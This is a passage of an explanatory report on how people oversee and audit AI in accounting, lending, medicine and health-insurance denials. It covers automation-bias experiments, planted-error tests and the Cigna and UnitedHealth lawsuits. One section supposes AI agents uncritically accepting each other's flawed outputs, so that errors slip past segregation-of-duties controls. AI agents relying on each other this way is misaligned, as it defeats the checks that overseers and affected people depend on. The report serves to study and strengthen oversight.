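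The company can reduce the work by keeping a set of invoices with known answers and running every new version on it before release. The set should exclude invoices used to improve the prompt, because the results on those would look better than the agent's performance on new ones. The company can also run the old and new versions side by side, as Emett and colleagues suggest in an example about expense monitoring, and have people examine the invoices on which the two differ. This comparison shows what the update changed, but not the errors that both versions make.

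Benchmarking still suits the fixed parts of the process. The rule that stops any invoice scoring below the threshold is ordinary software, and so is a limit on the amount the agent can post. But the auditor has to test separately whether high-scoring matches are correct.

### Separate duties, shared accounts

Companies divide work so that no one person can make an error or commit a fraud and then hide it. Accountants call this segregation of duties. At the manufacturer, a buyer orders the goods, a warehouse worker records their arrival, a clerk matches the invoice and a manager reviews the spending.

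*Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (KPMG US, 2026) warns that a workflow with several agents can merge these separate roles into one process. In its example, one agent delegates invoice matching, discrepancy research and supplier communication to other agents, then sends the resolved issue for final approval.

Suppose an invoice is $3,000 higher than the order, and the supplier writes that a buyer agreed to the increase by telephone. A careful clerk would ask the buyer. If the research agent accepts the supplier's explanation and the matching agent uses it without further checks, the invoice reaches the approver with the discrepancy apparently resolved. KPMG points out that agents may rely on one another's flawed outputs because checking them is not part of their tasks. The risk grows when all the agents run on the same model. Two independent checkers that each miss 10 per cent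 of false explanations would both miss only 1 per cent, but if they share a flaw and miss the same ones, 10 per cent get through.

Shared service accounts make such a case harder to reconstruct. If all the agents work under one account, the log shows that the account changed a tolerance, matched the invoice and released the payment, but not which agent took each step. Separate user IDs would improve the log, but agents that run on the same model can still repeat its flaw. KPMG recommends that companies give agents only the access they need, keep their actions traceable, and make sure people can intervene or shut them down.

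The KPMG paper gives good reasons to re-examine segregation of duties, but it includes no incidents or failure rates, so it doesn't show how often agents have undermined that control. KPMG also sells audits and advice to companies that use these systems.

### What a vendor's report covers

Vendors are building agents into the accounting software that companies already use. A company usually cannot inspect its vendor's controls, so it relies on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent accountant examines the vendor's controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. According to KPMG, a standard SOC 1 report may not address all the risks of an agent.

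A report could conclude that the vendor authorises every software update and restricts access to its servers. Neither conclusion is about how accurately the agent matches this manufacturer's invoices. KPMG advises companies to check whether the report's control objectives explicitly cover AI, and to obtain reports on significant subcontractors. For the manufacturer, these might include the company that supplies the model.

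SOC 1 reports also list controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. KPMG expects that, as AI enters more processes, reducing the risk of errors may increasingly depend on these controls, which people perform. If the report lists the review of low-confidence matches as a customer control and nobody at the manufacturer does it, the control does not exist, even if the accountant's opinion of the vendor is favourable. Certificates of good AI governance can help a company choose a vendor, but they are weaker evidence than a SOC 1 report because, as KPMG notes, they generally do not directly address the risks in a financial reporting process.

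### What US regulators have issued since June 2026

Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, raised the same concern about vendors at a conference on 4 June 2026. He asked whether managers know what their service providers' systems contain and what assurance they get about the AI in them. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that he also questioned companies' controls over the data that AI uses, and asked how often they update their risk assessments now that employees at all levels can experiment with AI. He thought the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance and said the staff would probably issue reminders instead.

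On 3 December, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the responsible use of "Super Intelligence" in financial reporting, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The SEC now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general to follow Executive Order 14434, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026).

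*SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, summarises Hohl's position that existing laws and control frameworks still apply and that managers cannot transfer their responsibility for the financial statements to technology suppliers. Hohl's office accepts that opaque systems may create different risks from conventional IT. It has found that companies mostly use AI for tasks such as accounting research and document review, but some have begun to use it for closing their books, consolidating accounts and internal control. The manufacturer's agent is therefore ahead of common practice. Hohl's statement is not binding. A note to Hohl's earlier remarks in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* explains that SEC staff statements have no legal force.

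The PCAOB's announcements over the same period mostly concern its agenda, procedures and enforcement. In June it created a process for audit firms to ask how its standards apply (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026). It later updated its standard-setting and research agendas after its first public comment period (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026). On 10 November it announced five specialised enforcement units, including a Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026). None of these announcements explains how to test a client's AI agent, so auditors still have to work from AS 2201.

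The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards auditors use in many other countries, has gone further on evidence. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that in August the board proposed a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. In November it published non-binding guidance, but the guide concerns the AI tools that auditors use themselves.

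### Can executives certify a process they cannot explain?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally answerable for its reports. Under section 302, both must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses. Under section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the violation is wilful.

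One objection to using AI agents is that no officer can honestly give such a certificate for an opaque process. An officer can have someone read the code of a fixed-rule program, and can ask a clerk why she approved an invoice, but cannot get a comparable explanation from a generative model and trust it. Confidence in the model rests on its past results, which may no longer predict its performance when the vendor changes the model or suppliers change their invoices.

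Supporters of technology-neutral standards can reply that the law has never required officers to understand every decision. The chief financial officer of a large company does not know what a clerk was thinking either, and auditors test the clerk's work by repeating it. FEI takes this view when it recommends validating outcomes, although its members include the executives who would benefit from a test they can pass. According to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins made a related argument about disclosure in March and cautioned against prescriptive mandates for every new technology.

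For invoices, the reply is persuasive. A clean test of 3,000 postings gives the officers better statistical evidence about the agent than a sample of 25 gave them about the clerk. The objection is strong again if nobody knows which version of the model is running, or if the company has tested only the queue. In those cases the officers lack evidence that the control works, and an explanation of the model's reasoning would not provide it.

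Technology-neutral standards don't specify how much testing is enough. Under AS 2201, one auditor might test 60 postings for the year and another 3,000 for each version of the agent, and both could defend their choice as a response to risk. In November 2025, Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, called for clear, principle-based guidance on validating models and documenting the work (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). Such guidance could specify when a new version needs a new test while keeping the existing duties.

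Outcome testing is also less useful where there is no right answer to compare with. An auditor can check an invoice against its order, but an estimate of what a factory will be worth in ten years may remain uncertain long after the officers have signed. For high-impact decisions, Emett and colleagues suggest keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision. A person would then have to make the estimate and defend its assumptions, and the auditor would face the old difficulty of assessing that person's judgement.

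## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The invoice example used an assumed detection rate: reviewers caught 70 per cent of the wrong matches in their queue. Researchers measure real detection rates by showing people AI outputs with known errors and counting how many errors they correct. The results range from about 20 per cent to more than 80 per cent, depending largely on the kind of error and who is checking.

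### Slips and misapplied rules

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States a task much like checking invoices. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, "according to the AI", which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier study. They scored each worker on seven of the tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

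Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors in which the AI had apparently confused digits, and about 77 per cent of those in which it took a number from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors they had to apply a definition to see, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, an invoice clerk can see that a price differs from the order, but she needs to know an accounting rule to see that the company should record a repair as an expense and not as an asset.

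Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This led them to reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. Time records did little to identify good reviews, because workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

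The participants were doing a short online job with nothing at stake, and more than half the figures they were scored on were wrong. Professionals checking a more accurate system might do better because they know the rules, or worse because they would rarely see an error.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and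 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated, and a real product that gave wrong suggestions 30 per cent of the time would probably lose its users' trust.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70 per cent chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors who received unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

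Averaging over all six cases hides part of the effect. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

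Better information at the moment of decision can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 doctors with AI training saw six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The warning depends on the accuracy of those ratings, and it may be missing when the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

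Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. An employer can respond by having reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the AI's suggestion. This also gives an auditor evidence of what the reviewer thought, but it uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

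### Overseers who reject good advice

People can also trust an AI too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well at the addition or repaid more.

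The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group worked alone, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Those with an AI knew which kind they had. They chose the applicant it graded higher only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the two grades were far apart, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

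Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Although they rejected much of the advice, they did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The researchers conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions were right.

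The mammogram and hiring results are compatible if reviewers' trust in AI depends on the setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. An auditor therefore can't assume that reviewers at a bank will catch errors at the rate measured in a hospital experiment.

### The effect of workload

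Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* gives the example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week after it introduces AI, while its review team stays the same size. Suppose the team has 100 hours a week. It could spend six minutes on each of 1,000 decisions, but only 72 seconds on each of 5,000. If it still spends six minutes on each, it can check one decision in five. A team that catches 70 per cent of the errors in the files it opens would then catch 14 per cent of all errors.

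*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether it is better to check a few files thoroughly or all of them quickly, using an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing planted defects. With nine lookups per draft, enough to check every line, the reviewer caught all the defects. With three it caught 48 per cent, and with one it caught 32 per cent. Full checks of one draft in nine would have taken the same effort as one lookup per draft, but would have found only about 11 per cent. The single lookups did better because the reviewer chose suspicious lines. The result for one lookup comes from only 25 defective drafts, but it favours checking every draft quickly.

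The same study's prompt set the time for a lookup at three minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time overall only if more than 4.5 per cent (27/600) of drafts were defective. A company with a more accurate AI could therefore rationally check less. That is much harder to justify when someone else bears the harm from an error, as a refused borrower does.

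Human reviewers may not sustain quick checks the way an AI reviewer can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until approval becomes a reflex, and that this can happen unnoticed, long before a failure. The paper is a framework for analysing risk and does not measure the effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of people overseeing AI agents, participants often missed defects that produced no visible sign and remained highly confident afterwards. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to establish how quickly vigilance fades, but they are consistent with the idea that a long run of correct outputs makes people careless.

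Reviewers who use an AI assistant can fail to check the assistant's own output. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for harmful behaviour in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI help. Their attempts succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time without help and 14.2 per cent with it, but they often accepted the assistant's assessments and draft reports with little change. Auditors who use such tools need the same checks as the reviewers they audit.

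### The Swedish case for fewer human checks

If reviewers miss so many errors, an organisation might do better to give some of them other work. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. The best evidence for removing a human check comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

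In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. About 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, or 45 per cent fewer, close to the 44.2 per cent reduction in workload recorded in the trial.

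The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the other results in their final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Result | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
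| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers is the most important result here because finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit. Some would never have caused symptoms, and detecting those raises the measured sensitivity without helping the patient. Fewer interval cancers suggest that screening missed fewer tumours that mattered.

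The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if its interval-cancer rate was no more than 20 per cent higher than the standard rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed because the upper limit was below 1.20. AusDoc's headline claims more than this. The interval includes 1, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, but does not establish that it prevented interval cancers.

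The trial's results still justify removing the second reader from most examinations in a similar programme. The second reading is meant to prevent missed cancers, and the trial counted those directly. If patients do at least about as well and radiologists read far fewer images, nobody needs to know how carefully each radiologist looked or why the AI gave a certain score.

Few organisations can produce comparable evidence. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, whatever the radiologist decided, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Companies also tend to switch a whole process to AI at once, which leaves no randomly chosen comparison group. Even with a comparison group, they would need many cases because serious errors are rare. The trial's 106,000 women had only about 175 interval cancers. Its final results appeared almost five years after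 the first woman enrolled, whereas the vendor of an invoice agent may replace the underlying model several times a year.

The MASAI trial also did not test screening without people, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did compare AI alone with two radiologists and found a similar number of cancers, with a ratio of 0.98. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using a pooled result from the prospective trials because they were designed to answer different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the benefits depend on the particular AI tool and its place in the screening process. A hospital that buys a different product therefore cannot assume it will get MASAI's result, and a bank that assigns one loan officer to each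 file has no second reviewer whom AI could replace.

### Why the override rate is not enough

Organisations without outcome evidence often measure the share of AI outputs that their staff change. This override rate depends only on the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch (*d*), and the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake (*f*).

Override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

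An auditor cannot work out from the override rate alone what share of AI errors reviewers catch, because the rate also depends on how many errors the AI makes and how often reviewers change correct recommendations. Suppose staff at two banks each review 10,000 loan recommendations and change 200, an override rate of 2 per cent, and never change a correct one. At one bank 250 recommendations were wrong, so staff caught 80 per cent of the errors and missed 50. At the other 2,000 were wrong, so staff caught 10 per cent and missed 1,800. Their override logs could look identical. The same 200 changes could also come from a bank whose software made no errors and whose staff wrongly changed 200 correct recommendations.

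A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, as the hiring and lending experiment showed. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Override statistics are still worth keeping, since a sudden change gives an auditor a reason to investigate.

To tell the two banks apart, an auditor can have an experienced officer decide 200 of the accepted files again without seeing the recommendation. The officer should find about one error at the careful bank and about 37 at the careless one. This works well when errors are common, but when they are rare the auditor needs a very large sample to find enough of them, and planting errors in the files may take less work.

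### A test with planted errors

Suppose a bank wants to know how many wrong recommendations its loan officers catch. Two senior officers choose 60 files on which they independently reached the same decision, and the bank gives each file a wrong recommendation. Over a month, it mixes these files with several thousand real ones without telling the loan officers which files are tests. It removes the test files before any letter goes out. The loan officers catch 42 of the 60, a detection rate of 70 per cent.

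Another 60 files would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses the observed rate *p* = 0.70, the number of errors *n* = 60, and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The resulting interval is about 57 to 80 per cent. The bank can reasonably conclude that its officers catch more than half of such errors, but it cannot show that they catch three-quarters. It would need to plant about 320 errors to narrow the interval to about five points either side. The calculation also assumes that the 60 files are independent, which would be misleading if one officer handled 40 of them.

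The bank can use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors its officers missed. If they also caught 84 real errors that month, and real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 84/0.70 = 120 real errors, of which they missed 36. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 0.70 gives a range of 21 to 63 missed errors.

But planted errors may well be easier to catch than real ones. The detection rate depends heavily on which kinds of error the bank plants. At the rates Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch about 42 of 60 planted errors (70 per cent) if 46 were confused digits and 14 were misapplied rules, but only about 26 (43 per cent) if those numbers were reversed. The bank should therefore plant errors in the same proportions as its software makes them, which it can estimate from complaints, corrections and repeated decisions. It should also report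 a separate detection rate for each kind.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that most AI reviewers caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. These studies did not test human reviewers, but a bank that plants only wrong figures would not find out whether its officers notice a missing bank statement.

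Litvak did not count false alarms, and a system that flags every sentence would catch every planted mistake. The bank can avoid this problem by also measuring how often officers change correct recommendations. It should plant only a few errors. If 0.5 per cent of real recommendations are wrong, 60 planted errors among 6,000 files triple the error rate, and officers who keep finding mistakes may become more careful than usual. Telling them about each planted error straight away could have the same effect, so the bank should wait until the test is over.

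Practice alone may not make reviewers better at catching errors. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad algorithmic advice over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. The researchers also report that child welfare experts did correct erroneous advice. The bank would need to repeat the test after it changes the software, the workload or the staff, and to take a separate sample of the decisions that go out automatically.

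## Health insurance denials in the United States

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay cannot plant errors to test the insurer's reviewers, as a bank can with its own loan officers. Patients, courts and investigators have to rely on records that the insurer kept for other purposes, such as time logs, denial rates, staff targets and the results of appeals. In two disputes over health insurance, clinicians were formally responsible for the refusals, but patients claim that software made the decisions.

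### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used to pay many small bills without question because a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Typically, a nurse screened the claim before a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, decided it. More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which made refusals cheap. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in March 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

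PxDx checks claims against a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as grounds for each procedure. The software covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, according to Healthcare Dive. Claims arrive after treatment, with a code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software flags the claim and sends it to a medical director in a batch. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials electronically without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

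Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by a medical director, Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

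Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its doctors examine claims before rejecting them. Cigna says on its website that it automatically pays 94 per cent of PxDx claims, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It also says that doctors and hospitals in its network should not bill patients for what it refuses to pay. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

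PxDx can speed up payments and still produce unreviewed denials. The dispute is about the 300,000 denials that ProPublica found over two months in early 2022. If Cigna paid 94 per cent of claims at once in that period and denied the rest, those denials came from about 5 million claims, of which it paid 4.7 million at once.

Cigna also denies that PxDx is an algorithm or uses AI. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it is a fixed rule, like the program that matches invoices to orders. An auditor could test it the same way, with one claim for each pair of codes. This would show whether the software follows the list, but not whether the list suits a patient whose reasons for a medical test are in their file.

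### What 1.2 seconds can prove

ProPublica's documents show that Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, a full batch of 50 would have taken a minute, and all 300,000 about 100 hours. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the same two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

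The time log is strong evidence that the doctors did not review each file, because no doctor can read 50 patients' records in a minute. The exception would be if the log measured only the final signature and the doctors had read the files beforehand, but the former doctors' accounts make that unlikely. An auditor could settle the question by checking the log of who opened each patient's file.

The log does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Some of the claims may have been for tests the patients did not need, as the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx maintains. Someone has to read a sample of the files to estimate how many denials were wrong.

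Cigna's managers had this information too, since the company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The scorecards suggest that the company knew how fast its doctors were working, which matters when a court decides who is accountable for the denials. They are weak evidence that Cigna pressed the doctors to hurry, because ProPublica does not report a quota or a penalty for slow work.

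### What the court has decided about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, mainly under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employers' benefit plans. According to the complaint, the plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, because they used PxDx to issue the denials.

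In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide just because "a medical director pushes the button". California law also lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He considered that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

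At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore establishes that a signature alone would not satisfy these plans, but leaves open whether Cigna's doctors did more than sign. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds.

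The judge made one factual finding, in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider. Cigna had no such letter for three of the six plaintiffs, and those three offered no evidence against her account. The judge concluded that PxDx had not handled their claims, so they could not challenge its use. The finding depends on Cigna's own description of its records, which patients have little way to check before Cigna hands over documents.

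Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleged that a 2016 letter mentioned PxDx, but that he learned of Cigna's use of it only from ProPublica's article. The judge dismissed two of his three claims as filed too late, partly because of that letter. A month later, Cigna denied having sent him a letter about that treatment on or around the date he gave.

All six plaintiffs lost their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining plaintiffs can still seek an order that changes how Cigna handles claims, so they may be able to correct the procedure for future patients without recovering the money for their own refused claims. The patients sued the companies, not the medical directors whose names are on the denials.

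By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers for both sides were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent all affected patients in a class action, and that Cigna respond in January 2027.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

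The second dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Some members need post-acute care after leaving hospital, such as in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed a tool called nH Predict that forecasts how long a patient will need this care.

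The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*). They allege that the company used nH Predict's forecasts to override the patients' doctors and pressed its staff to keep to the forecasts. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

A forecast can decide coverage in practice without being the official decision. Suppose a tool forecasts a 20-day nursing home stay for each of 100 patients, but half need 15 days and half need 25. If the insurer tells its reviewers to keep the average stay within a day of the forecast, they can still give every patient the right number of days. But if they must keep each stay within a day of the forecast, the patients who need 25 days each lose at least four. Plaintiffs who want to rely on a staff target therefore need its exact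 wording and evidence that it changed decisions, for instance that reviewers departed from the forecast less often after the target took effect.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let the families sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the surviving claims concern plan documents that say clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs rely on the insurer's promise about who would make those decisions.

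UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work. Wider disclosure could matter because a single patient's file may show only that a physician signed, while training materials and targets could show how much freedom the physician had.

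On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota wholly or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026), according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Chipman and Graham explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) that the court allowed this discovery because the case is about whether the insurer kept its contractual promises.

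In May the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents and reset the timetable for the class action. In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's late request to add the defence that courts may not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The court did not find in any of these orders that nH Predict made a coverage decision or that any denial was wrong.

### Denial rates in the Senate investigation

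The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined post-acute care at UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Together they cover nearly 60 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. The subcommittee's majority staff drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the companies, according to RISE Health's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*.

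The investigation focused on prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose every year while the company was introducing automated processes. The investigators concluded that the data suggested the insurers were deliberately targeting expensive care and putting financial gain ahead of medical judgement.

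These findings have a firmer basis than the allegations in a complaint because they come from the insurers' own records. But they are the conclusions of one political party's staff, and no court has tested them. Organisations with a financial interest in the outcome also welcomed *Refusal of Recovery*. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and home-care providers, said in *Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data* that the findings were consistent with its members' experience.

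An insurer's denial rate can rise after automation even if the additional denials are correct. Suppose the rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent after the insurer installs a tool. If 20 per cent of requests had always failed to meet the coverage rules, the old reviewers were approving at least half of those, and the tool may have corrected their mistakes. If only 10 per cent failed, at least half of the denials made with the tool are wrong. The rate could also rise because the insurer tightened its rules or received different kinds of requests that year. To separate these explanations, an auditor could have independent clinicians decide a sample of requests from before and after the tool was installed, without knowing the date or the original decision.

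An insurer's internal forecasts can be better evidence of what caused denials than its denial rates. ProPublica reports that in 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Because they predicted these denials before making the change, it is hard to explain them by a change in patients. But the estimate does not show how many of those patients needed the test.

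The subcommittee's staff recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, carry out targeted audits when denial rates rise sharply. They also proposed rules to limit the influence of predictive tools on human decisions, according to AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* (2024). A sharp rise would then be a reason to examine the files, even if it proved nothing by itself.

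### Why appeals do not give the error rate

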